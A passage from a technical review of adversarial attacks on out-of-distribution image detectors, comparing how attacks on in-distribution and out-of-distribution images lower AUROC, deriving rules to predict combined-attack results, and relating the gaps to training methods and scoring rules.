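For one kind of detector, the doubling is exact, at least in what can be proved about it. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, built a detector whose score can't change by more than the distance between two inputs. An attack of length $\varepsilon$ therefore moves any score by at most $\varepsilon$, and attacks on both sides close a gap by at most $2\varepsilon$. This gives a certified AUROC, a lower bound that no attack within the budget can break:

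$$A_{\text{both}} \;\ge\; P[\,g(Y) - g(X) > 2\varepsilon\,].$$

A one-sided attack of length $2\varepsilon$ gives the same bound as an attack of length $\varepsilon$ on each side. With one MNIST digit as the ID class and the other nine as OOD, the average AUROC was 95.5% on clean images, and the certified average was 93.2% at a budget of 8/255 on each side. The 93.2% is therefore also guaranteed against a one-sided attack of 16/255.

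These budgets limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is much stricter than applying the same limit to each pixel. Changing each of MNIST's 784 pixels by 8/255 would produce a change 28 times as long as a Euclidean limit of 8/255 allows. The guarantee also lowers performance when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10, with one class as ID, the detector then averaged only 57.4%.

Most detectors have no such limit on their scores, so the doubling claim has to be checked against data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran all four conditions at both 4/255 and 8/255, which makes a simple test possible. Suppose that an attack moves every score on a side by the same amount, in proportion to the budget. Attacking both sides at 4/255 then closes the gap by the average of what the two one-sided attacks achieve at 8/255. The combined AUROC at the small budget should fall between the two one-sided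 AUROCs at the large one. For CIFAR-10:

| Detector | ID attacked, 8/255 | OOD attacked, 8/255 | Combined, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT, Mahalanobis distance | 57.2% | 58.6% | 57.9% |
| ATD | 83.7% | 86.2% | 88.3% |
| ALOE, softmax confidence | 66.4% | 53.8% | 37.3% |
| Vision transformer, softmax confidence | 44.8% | 17.2% | 1.3% |

HAT fits the claim almost exactly. When both sides are attacked, ATD does slightly better than doubling implies, while ALOE and the vision transformer do far worse.

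The difference comes from how quickly AUROC falls as the attack budget grows. When the OOD images were attacked, the vision transformer's AUROC fell from 97.5% to 28.0% at 4/255, but only to 17.2% at 8/255. Half the budget caused most of the drop, so two half-budget attacks lowered AUROC much more than one full-budget attack. ATD showed the opposite pattern, with attacks on its ID images lowering AUROC by 2.8 points at 4/255 and a further 7.8 points at 8/255. "Effectively doubled" is therefore a fair description for adversarially trained detectors such as HAT and ATD, but it understates the difficulty of the combined setting for detectors that fail under small perturbations.

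### Predicting the combined AUROC

If scores follow normal distributions and each attack shifts all the scores on its side by a constant, the AUROCs with no attack, with only in-distribution inputs attacked, and with only out-of-distribution inputs attacked determine the AUROC with both attacked. None of these papers states this rule, but it takes only a few lines to derive.

Suppose ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{ID}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{OOD}}$, and the mean OOD score exceeds the mean ID score by $d$. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is then normal, with mean $d$ and standard deviation $s = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{ID}}^2+\sigma_{\text{OOD}}^2}$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Let $z =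 \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, which equals $d/s$ on clean data. An AUROC of 50% gives $z = 0$, and 84.1% gives $z = 1$.

An attack that raises every ID score by $a$ reduces the mean difference to $d-a$. One that lowers every OOD score by $b$ reduces it to $d-b$, and both together reduce it to $d-a-b$. The spread $s$ stays the same throughout. Hence

$$z_{\text{both}} = \frac{d-a-b}{s} = \frac{d-a}{s}+\frac{d-b}{s}-\frac{d}{s} = z_{\text{ID}} + z_{\text{OOD}} - z_{\text{clean}}.$$

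For ATD on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs have $z$ values of 1.58 (clean), 0.98 (ID attacked) and 1.09 (OOD attacked). When both are attacked, the rule gives 0.98 + 1.09 − 1.58 = 0.49, or an AUROC of 69%. The measured value was 69.3%. The predictions in the next table are calculated from the published figures. All five rows use CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, and "adversarial training" is the 2022 baseline classifier trained on attacked images.

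| Detector and OOD data | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined, predicted | Combined, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD, average of eight sets | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69% | 69.3% |
| HALO, CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 47% | 48.9% |
| Adversarial training, Mahalanobis, average of eight sets | 77.1% | 42.9% | 52.7% | 20% | 23.2% |
| Adversarial training, relative Mahalanobis, average of eight sets | 83.6% | 43.6% | 52.3% | 14% | 15.1% |
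| OpenGAN on features, average of eight sets | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 2% | 26.6% |

The rule works well for the first four rows but fails badly for OpenGAN. For HALO, it underestimates the measured value on all six OOD sets in the 2025 comparison, by amounts ranging from 0.4 points on MNIST to 4.1 on SVHN.

The rule also accounts for most of the difference between the two Mahalanobis detectors' combined AUROCs. The relative Mahalanobis detector has a higher clean AUROC but the same one-sided AUROCs, so each attack must have shifted its scores further, and these larger shifts add up when both sides are attacked. Under the rule, when two detectors have the same one-sided AUROCs, the one with the higher clean AUROC should have the lower combined AUROC.

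This can even reverse a ranking. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared HAT with TRADES, an adversarial training method that balances accuracy against stability under attack. Averaged over six OOD sets and three training runs, the results were:

| Method | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined, predicted | Combined, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 71.9% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 45% | 46.3% |
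| HAT | 76.3% | 58.2% | 62.6% | 42% | 43.7% |

HAT is ahead in the first three conditions and behind in the fourth, as the rule predicts. The reversal is not certain, because HAT's combined AUROC had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across runs, about as large as the difference between the methods. But the first three columns alone give no reason to expect a reversal.

### Where the rule breaks down

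OpenGAN may break the rule for several reasons. One possible cause is averaging over datasets. Because the inverse normal is not linear, averaged AUROCs need not follow the rule even when it holds on each dataset. Suppose a detector scores 100% on one OOD set in all four conditions. On another set it scores 90% clean, 30% under either one-sided attack, and 1% in the combined setting, as the rule predicts. The averages are 95%, 65%, 65% and 50.5%, but applying the rule to the first three gives 19%.

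Azizmalayeri and colleagues report separate results for each of the eight OOD sets and CIFAR-100, and these rule out this explanation for OpenGAN. ATD's combined AUROC is within two points of the prediction on all nine datasets. For OpenGAN, the rule predicts at most about 2% on every dataset, but the measured values range from 10.1% on CIFAR-100 to 38.5% on COIL-100, a collection of object photographs.

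The rule can also fail for bounded scores when many of them sit at the limit and an attack can't push them any further. A bound alone doesn't cause this, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and an increasing function can stretch a bounded scale into an unbounded one. For example, a detector might give every OOD input the maximum score of 1, and give 60% of ID inputs 0 and the other 40% 1. Its clean AUROC is 80%. If an attack can move any score to 0 or 1, the AUROC falls to 50% with the ID inputs attacked and 30% with the OOD inputs attacked. The rule predicts 9% when both are attacked, but the true value is 0%. Because the prediction here is too high, this error can't explain OpenGAN, whose combined AUROC is much higher than predicted.

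Uneven shifts do produce errors in the right direction. Consider an attack that either succeeds completely, sending an ID input above every OOD score, or has no effect at all. Let it succeed on a share $p$ of ID inputs, regardless of their clean scores, and let the corresponding attack on OOD inputs succeed on a share $q$. A pair keeps its value only if both attacks fail, so $A_{\text{both}} = (1-p)(1-q)A_{\text{clean}}$. The one-sided figures are $(1-p)A_{\text{clean}}$ and $(1-q)A_{\text{clean}}$, which gives

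$$A_{\text{both}} = \frac{A_{\text{ID}} \times A_{\text{OOD}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

For OpenGAN's averages, this formula gives 20.7%, much closer to the measured 26.6% than the $z$ rule's 2%. It is within a percentage point on two individual datasets, giving 30.9% on MNIST (measured 30.3%) and 9.8% on CIFAR-100 (measured 10.1%). For ATD it gives 76.5%, which is too high. Attacks on ATD probably move most scores by similar amounts, while those on OpenGAN probably succeed fully on some images and barely affect others.

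Uneven shifts don't explain all of the differences between the formula and the measured values. The formula gives 21.6% on the bird photographs and 25.8% on COIL-100, but the measured values are 34.5% and 38.5%. OpenGAN's dependence on the rest of the batch may also contribute. In training mode, batch normalisation, a common network component, rescales an image's features by the mean and spread of the current batch. If an attack shifts a whole batch in the same direction, the rescaling can cancel part of the shift, and then neither the $z$ rule nor the ordering proof applies. The published figures aren't enough to separate this effect from that of uneven shifts.

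Both formulas can estimate the combined AUROC for papers that don't report it. Stoica and colleagues claim "symmetric robustness" for ROSS because it performs about equally well against either attack. With GEN as the underlying score and CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, its AUROC is 84.7% clean, 56.9% with the ID images attacked and 54.3% with the OOD images attacked at 8/255. PRO, an earlier detector using the same score, scored 56.0% and 10.5% under the two attacks, so ROSS is much less vulnerable to attacks on OOD images. But similar AUROCs under separate attacks don't show that one threshold can withstand both. ROSS's combined AUROC is about 23% by the $z$ rule and about 36% by the all-or-nothing formula. Both estimates are well below the 50% that a detector would get by giving every input the same score.

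## What do the gaps reveal about how a detector was trained?

The gap between a detector's clean AUROC and its AUROC under attack can be much larger for attacks on ID inputs than for attacks on OOD inputs, or the reverse. Training may explain this difference for some detectors, but not for all. Results for simple two-dimensional models and some photograph detectors fit the idea that training on attacked ID images protects against false alarms and training on attacked outliers protects against misses. TRADES is an exception, because it trains on no outliers and still withstands both attacks about equally.

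### What each method attacks during training

In the table below, $x$ is an ID training image with label $y$, $x'$ is an auxiliary outlier, $p(x)$ is the network's prediction, and $u$ is the uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability. CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, averaged over the data, and each $\max_\delta$ is an attack within the budget.

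| Method | Loss on ID images | Loss on outliers | Attacked in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | $\text{CE}(p(x), y)$ | $\lambda\,\text{KL}(p(x'), u)$ | nothing |
| ACET | $\text{CE}(p(x), y)$ | $\lambda \max_\delta \max_k \log p_k(x'+\delta)$ | outliers |
| ATOM | $\text{CE}(p(x), y)$ | $\lambda \max_\delta \text{CE}(p(x'+\delta), K+1)$ | outliers |
| TRADES | $\text{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_\delta \text{KL}(p(x), p(x+\delta))$ | none | ID images |
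| AOE | $\max_\delta \text{CE}(p(x+\delta), y)$ | $\lambda\,\text{CE}(p(x'), u)$ | ID images |
| ALOE | $\max_\delta \text{CE}(p(x+\delta), y)$ | $\lambda \max_\delta \text{CE}(p(x'+\delta), u)$ | both |
| HALO | $\text{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta_1 \max_\delta \text{KL}(p(x), p(x+\delta)) + \gamma\,\text{CE}(p(x+2\delta), \tilde y)$ | $\eta\,[\text{KL}(p(x'), u) + \beta_2 \max_\delta \text{KL}(p(x'), p(x'+\delta))]$ | both |
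| ATD | $\max_\delta -\log D(\phi(x+\delta))$ | $\alpha \max_\delta -\log(1 - D(\phi(x'+\delta)))$ | both |

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) introduced ACET. Its training outliers were blurred noise images, half made from random noise and half by shuffling the pixels of training images. The training attack raised the network's highest confidence on these images within a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, almost ten times the usual 8/255.

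ATOM (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) selects the outliers it trains on. For CIFAR-10, it scores 400,000 random outliers before each pass through the data, discards the 50,000 with the lowest OOD scores and trains on the next 100,000, which are fairly hard for the current model to recognise as OOD. It attacks half of each batch and leaves the rest clean.

TRADES has one term for accuracy on clean images and another that penalises any change in the prediction under attack. HALO applies the same idea to outliers. It also has a third ID term, taken from HAT, which trains the network on an image moved twice as far as the attack moved it, with the label $\tilde y$ that an ordinary classifier gives to $x+\delta$. This term is meant to stop the network from becoming insensitive to changes much larger than the attack budget.

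In ATD, $\phi$ is a HAT network that turns images into features, and $D$ is the discriminator. A generator produces artificial OOD features for $D$ to reject, which adds a third loss term with weight $1-\alpha$. ATD doesn't attack these generated features.

On ID images, most of these training attacks differ from the attack in the test. Suppose a ten-class network is 99% confident that an image shows a horse. An ID-to-OOD attack would flatten the prediction to 10% per class, which gives a KL divergence of 2.2 from the original prediction. Shifting the prediction to deer, with 0.1% left for each other class, gives 6.8. The TRADES attack maximises this divergence, so it tends to produce a confident wrong label, which a confidence-based detector would accept as ID.

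HALO's training attack on outliers does match the test attack on OOD images. If the clean prediction is exactly uniform, the KL term equals the negative average log-probability plus a constant, and the test attack raises the same quantity.

### Two toy experiments

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the simple account on points in a plane. The two ID classes lay in two squares, each three units wide, and the outliers lay in two more squares. The attack could move each coordinate by up to 1.5. They drew 1,000 training points from each ID class and from the outliers, and trained a small network in four ways, all using clean ID points and clean outliers. The detector flagged a point when the network's confidence was below 0.9.

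| Also attacked in training | ID points under attack | Outliers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | some flagged | some accepted |
| ID points | all accepted | some accepted |
| outliers | some flagged | all flagged |
| both | all accepted | all flagged |

Training a detector on attacks against one type of input, in-distribution or out-of-distribution, protected it only against attacks on that type. Lyons Keenan and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are not interchangeable and that a detector needs both attacks in training.

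The layout left enough room for both, because the nearest ID and outlier squares are four units apart and attacks from the two sides together cover at most three. A boundary in the remaining unit is safe from attacks from either side. More generally, a boundary in a gap of width $w$ can be at least $\varepsilon$ away from both sides only if $w \ge 2\varepsilon$. In a narrower gap, any extra margin for one side reduces the margin for the other.

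Azizmalayeri and colleagues found signs of such a conflict in their own two-dimensional example, in which a discriminator separated ID points from outliers and randomly generated points. Attacking the ID points during training, with a budget of 1, widened the accepted region around them, but less on the side facing the outliers. Attacking only the outliers moved the boundary closer to the ID points on that side, which slightly improved protection against misses but made false alarms easier to cause. Attacking both expanded the accepted region mainly in directions where there were no outliers.

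Photographs of different subjects usually differ by far more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, so the images themselves seldom cause this conflict. It can still arise if the network's boundary is badly placed.

Both examples are much easier than a real test. In HALO's example, the attacked outliers came from the same squares as the training outliers, whereas CIFAR-100 photographs differ from the auxiliary images. HALO's example also used a single threshold for each network. One-sided AUROC doesn't use a fixed threshold, so a network that fails at a confidence of 0.9 could still score well.

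### The profiles on photographs

Lyons Keenan and colleagues obtained the following AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset and a budget of 8/255:

| Method | Attacked in training | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | nothing | 90.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | outliers | 91.4% | 3.3% | 49.8% | 0.1% |
| TRADES | ID images | 71.7% | 57.3% | 58.6% | 44.5% |
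| ALOE | both | 73.8% | 50.8% | 53.7% | 31.9% |
| ATD | both | 80.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% | 35.0% |
| HALO | both | 83.4% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 48.9% |

Outlier exposure separates clean images well, but attacking the ID images makes almost every CIFAR-10 photograph score higher than almost every CIFAR-100 photograph. Attacking the OOD images does the same damage. Training on clean outliers teaches the network which images to reject, but here it gave no protection against small changes to those images.

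ATOM, which trains on attacked outliers and clean ID images, is the clearest case for the simple account. It is far less vulnerable to attacks on OOD images than to attacks on ID images. With OOD images attacked, its AUROC ranged from 49.8% to 89.2% depending on which of the six OOD sets was used. With ID images attacked, it never exceeded 25.7%. The protection against attacks on OOD images is only partial, since an AUROC of 49.8% is no better than giving every image the same score.

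Chen and colleagues could not have found this weakness in their original evaluation of ATOM, because they attacked only the OOD images. In their ablation, attacking outliers during training did help the detector catch attacked OOD images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, ATOM missed 20.6% of attacked OOD images, while a version trained on the same kind of mined outliers without attacks missed 99.9%.

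A detector can fail even against attacks on the side that was attacked during its training. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, Lyons Keenan and colleagues (2025) measured an AUROC of at most 0.03% for ATOM under attacks on OOD images, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues had earlier measured 72.8%. In the 2025 results, ATOM's AUROC on clean TinyImageNet images was 47.1%, which is below chance, so that training run may have gone wrong.

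TRADES doesn't fit the simple account. It loses 14.4 and 13.1 points under the two attacks, although its training attacked only ID images and included no outliers. It also beats ALOE in all three attacked conditions, even though ALOE trains on both kinds of attacked image. When OOD images are attacked, TRADES beats ALOE on all six OOD sets except MNIST. The two methods also differ in their ID training loss, so this comparison doesn't show that attacking outliers is harmful.

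The weakness of TRADES is its low clean AUROC. *RobustBench* (2020) similarly reports that many robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were worse than ordinary ones at detecting clean OOD images by softmax confidence.

HALO has the best attacked AUROCs in the table, but its gaps are larger than those of TRADES. It loses 16.6 points when ID images are attacked and 15.9 when OOD images are attacked. After converting the AUROCs to $z$ values, HALO still loses more (0.53 and 0.52) than TRADES (0.39 and 0.36). HALO is ahead under attack because its clean AUROC is 11.7 points higher, so a small gap is not enough to identify the better detector.

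### Protection can carry over from ID images to OOD images

Other experiments confirm that attacking ID images in training also protects against misses. Chen and colleagues compared several versions of ALOE with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, softmax confidence as the score and a budget of 1/255. They attacked both sides in the test:

| Training | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 10.3% |
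| ID images attacked, no outliers | 66.7% |
| ID images attacked, clean outliers | 78.4% |
| Both attacked | 91.3% |

The classifier trained without outliers had an AUROC of 66.7% when both the ID and OOD images were attacked, 56.4 points higher than the ordinary classifier. It must have scored at least 66.7% with only the OOD images attacked, since attacking both sides can't give a higher AUROC than attacking one. By comparison, attacking the outliers as well as the ID images during training added 12.9 points.

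Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, attacked OOD images with a budget of 1.0, measured as the Euclidean length of the change. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored 1.6%, averaged over several OOD sets. Adversarial training on ID images alone raised this to 42.0% with a training budget of 0.25, and to 57.4% with a budget of 0.5. ACET, trained on attacked outliers, reached 81.9%. Adversarial training on ID images gave substantial protection against misses, but much less than training on attacked outliers.

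One ablation of ATD shows a similar effect with the usual budget of 8/255:

| Feature network | Discriminator training | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | no attacks | 94.7% | 74.1% | 72.0% | 51.1% |
| HAT | ID images and outliers attacked | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |
| ordinary classifier | ID images and outliers attacked | 70.6% | 26.3% | 14.7% | 2.9% |

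The first detector's training included attacks only while its HAT network was learning features from ID images, yet its two one-sided AUROCs are only 2.1 points apart. Attacking the discriminator's training data as well raised the ID-side AUROC by 9.6 points and the OOD-side AUROC by 14.2. The third detector's discriminator was trained on attacked images of both kinds, but the detector still failed under both attacks. Its features came from a network with no adversarial training. Training only the discriminator on attacked data is not enough, because a discriminator can do little if small changes to the image move the features too far.

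The carry-over may occur because ID and OOD images pass through the same layers. To keep classifying an attacked image of a horse as "horse", a network has to rely on features that small changes can't easily alter, and it uses many of the same features to score an unfamiliar photograph. In HALO's toy example, by contrast, the ID and outlier squares are in separate parts of the plane, so training on one may have little effect on the boundary around the other. Li and colleagues also pursue robustness on both ID and OOD inputs without a large outlier set, by smoothing the loss landscape so that small changes have less effect.

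In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested attacks that try to make a classifier assign an image to a class of the attacker's choice. Against classifiers defended on ID data, these attacks succeeded up to four times as often when they started from OOD images as from ID images. Adding a small number of attacked OOD images to robust training helped, even against OOD datasets left out of the training.

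### Does protection carry over in the other direction?

Results for ATOM suggest that attacking outliers in training does little to protect ID images, but results for ACET seem to contradict this. Under attacks with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labelled none of the ID images correctly, whereas ACET labelled 52.3% correctly without having trained on any attacked ID images. Adversarial training on ID images reached 70.4%. Augustin and colleagues suggest that ACET learns not to let spurious features change its confidence, and that this carries over to ID images. The effect was weaker on SVHN, where ACET reached 28.8% and adversarial training reached 68.1%.

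These figures measure whether an attack changes the label, not whether it raises the OOD score, so a detector with these figures could still be weak to ID-to-OOD attacks, as ATOM is.

The difference in direction may arise because the two kinds of training have different requirements. The network has to keep an attacked ID image in its class, but it only has to keep an attacked outlier separate from all the classes. It can do the latter by flagging anything slightly unusual, which makes ID images easy to push over the boundary. Azizmalayeri and colleagues saw the boundary tighten in this way in their toy example. Selecting hard outliers, as ATOM does, might strengthen the effect, though none of these experiments tests that.

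Attacking outliers doesn't always help the OOD side most, either. AOE and ALOE differ only in whether they attack the outliers in training. In the 2022 results, with softmax confidence as the score and a budget of 8/255, the simple account predicts that ALOE should gain mainly when the OOD images are attacked:

| Method | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOE | 78.0% | 54.4% | 52.7% | 28.5% |
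| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |

ALOE's AUROC was 12.0 points higher than AOE's when the ID images were attacked, but only 1.1 points higher when the OOD images were attacked. With ID images attacked, two of the eight OOD sets raised ALOE's average considerably. It scored 93.6% on LSUN and 92.2% on iSUN, but averaged only 57.5% on the other six. Without matching figures for AOE, we can't tell whether ALOE's advantage would remain if those two sets were left out.

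If AUROC is near zero both when only ID images are attacked and when only OOD images are attacked, adversarial training was probably absent or ineffective. If AUROC falls sharply only when ID images are attacked, training may have included attacks on outliers but not on ID images, although the scoring rule can also make one attack more damaging. Similar drops under each attack suggest that training included attacks on ID images, but they don't show whether it also included attacks on outliers.

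### Adding outliers and changing the balance

Outliers can improve all four AUROCs at once. Two matched pairs in the HALO ablation show this. Adding HALO's two outlier terms to TRADES gives HALO without the helper term, and adding them to HAT gives the full HALO. In each pair, the weights on the ID terms are the same. Averaged over six OOD sets and three runs, the gains in percentage points were:

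| Starting method | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | +18.3 | +18.1 | +17.1 | +12.6 |
| HAT | +15.7 | +19.5 | +17.6 | +16.7 |

In both pairs, the gain was slightly larger with ID images attacked than with OOD images attacked. Much of the benefit probably comes from better separation before attack, which also helps when attacks move the scores. The two outlier terms were added at the same time, so these pairs don't show how much of the gain depends on attacked outliers and how much clean ones would provide. Raising $\eta$, the weight on both outlier terms, also improved AUROC in all four conditions but slightly lowered classification accuracy.

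Lyons Keenan and colleagues then tried to shift the balance between the two sides by varying $\beta_1$, the weight on robustness for ID images, and $\beta_2$, the weight on robustness for outliers. They kept $\eta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, trained each setting three times, and compared the best setting for each side with the default:

| Setting | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | ID attacked | OOD attacked |
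|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for ID attacks | 3 | 2 | 77.99% | 80.42% |
| Default | 3 | 3 | 77.58% | 80.14% |
| Best for OOD attacks | 2 | 5 | 77.60% | 80.73% |

The differences go in the expected direction, but they are tiny. The ratio of $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$ falls from 1.5 to 0.4 between the two tuned settings, yet the setting tuned for ID attacks has an AUROC only 0.39 points higher under ID attacks, and the one tuned for OOD attacks is only 0.31 points higher under OOD attacks. Under the attack it was tuned for, each setting is ahead on five of the six OOD sets.

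The ablation reports that HALO's results at its default weights vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.19 points when ID images are attacked and 0.27 when OOD images are attacked. The differences are therefore not much larger than the variation between runs. Choosing the best settings after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the differences.

Larger weights increased protection only up to a point. Beyond that, AUROC fell under both attacks, perhaps because one objective began to dominate the others. Raising both weights from 3 to 6 improved the combined AUROC but lowered both one-sided AUROCs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attribute this to the lower clean AUROC at the higher weights.

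The weights would be hard to infer from the published gaps, because all three settings score 2.4 to 3.1 points higher under attacks on the OOD images than under attacks on the ID images, including the setting that puts more weight on ID robustness.

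## Can the scoring rule alone make one attack more damaging?

A detector can be weaker on one side because of its scoring rule, even when the network behind it stays the same. Azizmalayeri and colleagues computed several scores from one vision transformer with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, and attacked each score with a budget of 8/255. The AUROCs are averages over eight OOD sets:

| Score | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Combined |
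|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.1% | 42.7% | 44.6% | 2.5% |

Attacking the OOD images does far more damage than attacking the ID images when the detector scores by softmax confidence, and the reverse is true for the Mahalanobis distance. With the relative distance, the two attacks do almost equal damage, but attacking both sets of images makes it fail as badly as the other two scores.

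The same reversal appears in the five other networks that they tested with these scores, all of which had some form of adversarial training:

| Network | Softmax, ID attacked | Softmax, OOD attacked | Mahalanobis, ID attacked | Mahalanobis, OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 44.8% | 17.2% | 13.6% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 44.2% | 42.9% | 52.7% |
| HAT | 56.0% | 54.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
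| OSAD | 41.1% | 40.7% | 37.5% | 43.2% |
| AOE | 54.4% | 52.7% | 36.1% | 48.4% |
| ALOE | 66.4% | 53.8% | 36.9% | 47.9% |

Some of these gaps are tiny, but their direction is the same in every row, and also in all six networks when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the only exception is HAT with the Mahalanobis distance, where the gap is reversed by 0.3 points. ALOE is the hardest case for inferring how a network was trained from its gaps. It looks better protected against false alarms than against misses when scored by softmax confidence, but better protected against misses when scored by distance.

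### Landing among the other group or going past it

A likely explanation is that some attacks push images' scores further than others, relative to the scores of the opposite group. If attacked ID images end up with the same spread of scores as ordinary OOD images, either image in an ID-OOD pair is equally likely to score higher, and the AUROC is 50%. If the attack pushes the ID images' scores past those of the OOD images, the AUROC falls towards 0%. On this reading, attacked ID images land among the OOD images under softmax confidence, while attacked OOD images overshoot the ID images. Under the Mahalanobis distance, the attacked ID images overshoot the OOD images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not test this interpretation of the published figures.

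The attacks must have moved most of the images on both sides, because the transformer's combined AUROC is 0.2% with softmax confidence and 0.0% with the Mahalanobis distance. A figure near 50% could also arise if half the attacks failed completely and the other half overshot, but the formula derived earlier for such all-or-nothing attacks would then put the combined AUROC at about 8% with softmax confidence and 7% with the Mahalanobis distance.

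The AUROC can fall below 50%, however. When the budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255, the transformer's softmax AUROC fell from 57.8% to 44.8% with ID images attacked, and its Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 57.1% to 49.5% with OOD images attacked. Both might have fallen further with a larger budget. With TinyImageNet as the ID dataset and a budget of 4/255, a transformer using the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 19.8% with ID images attacked and 20.8% with OOD images attacked, so both attacks probably pushed the attacked images' scores past those of the unattacked images.

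### Which end of the scale has room

The limits of each score may explain which attack overshoots first. With ten classes, the highest softmax probability lies between 10% and 100%. Since AUROC uses only the order of the scores, we can replace each probability $p$ with its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, without changing the AUROC:

| Highest probability | 10% | 50% | 99% | 99.99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
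| Log-odds | −2.2 | 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 | no limit |

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives an ID image 99% confidence and an OOD image 50%. An attacker who raises the OOD image's confidence to 99.99% moves its score past the ID image's, and can keep going because the score has no limit as confidence approaches 100%. An attacker who lowers the ID image's confidence can move its score at most 2.2 units past the OOD image's, because confidence is lowest when all ten probabilities are equal.

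The Mahalanobis distance is the other way round. It has no upper limit, so an ID-to-OOD attack can push an image's features almost indefinitely far from the class centres. An OOD-to-ID attack has to bring the features close to one particular centre, and it can't reduce the distance below zero.

An attack still has some room to lower an OOD image's distance below that of a typical ID image, because ordinary ID images don't sit exactly at the centre of their class. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked a large vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset. Typical squared distances were about 1,000 for ID images and 2,800 for OOD images. For Gaussian features, the average squared distance equals the number of features, which is 1,024 in this network. A small change to a CIFAR-100 image of a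 crab raised its squared distance from about 1,000 to 2,800. Another lowered the squared distance of a CIFAR-10 airplane from about 2,800 to 600, well below that of a typical ID image.

These are single examples, and they show only that overshooting towards zero is possible. For AUROC, Fort attacked 128 OOD images and left the ID images alone. At a budget of 1/255, the results were:

| Score | Clean | OOD attacked |
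|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |

Attacking OOD images again harms detection by softmax confidence more than detection by Mahalanobis distance. Fort recommends the relative distance as an improvement that adds little computation, but its advantage depends on the test. With SVHN as the OOD dataset, the attacked AUROCs were 34.5% for the plain distance and 43.2% for the relative one, a much smaller difference. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that the relative distance did slightly worse than the plain one against attacks on OOD images.

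Image size matters even more. The network takes 384×384-pixel images, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR photographs first and then attacked them. That gave the attack 442,368 colour values to change instead of 3,072. When Fort attacked the images before enlarging them, the AUROC was 93.1% with the plain distance and 90.1% with the relative one. Two results for the same score and nominal budget can therefore differ by more than 50 points, depending on whether the images are attacked before or after they are enlarged.

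The relative distance may be more balanced because it subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole. Pushing an ID image's features away from all the training data raises both distances, so part of the increase cancels. That would make the ID-to-OOD attack less effective, which is consistent with the transformer's ID-attacked AUROC in the first table being 42.7% instead of 13.6%.

### Checking the explanation on other scores

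Entropy is limited in the same way as softmax confidence. It reaches its maximum when the prediction is flat, but a confident prediction can always become slightly more confident. In *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024) attacked an entropy score computed from CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. They treated six of CIFAR-10's classes as ID and the other four as OOD, and used a budget of only 1/255. The AUROC was 89.9% on clean images, 47.4% with ID images attacked, 13.8% with OOD images attacked and 2.7% with both attacked. With 20 classes of CIFAR-100 as ID and the other 80 as OOD, it was 36.9% with ID images attacked and 14.4% with OOD images attacked.

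The explanation predicts this pattern, but the attack on ID images was less direct. It raised the average log-probability, an imperfect substitute for entropy, whereas the attack on OOD images lowered the entropy itself. Part of the gap could therefore come from the ID attack being weaker.

The energy score offers a sharper test. It comes from the classifier's raw outputs before the softmax and has no limit at either end, so both attacks should be able to overshoot. Stoica and colleagues attacked it together with two softmax-based scores on an ordinary ResNet-18, a common image classifier, at 8/255:

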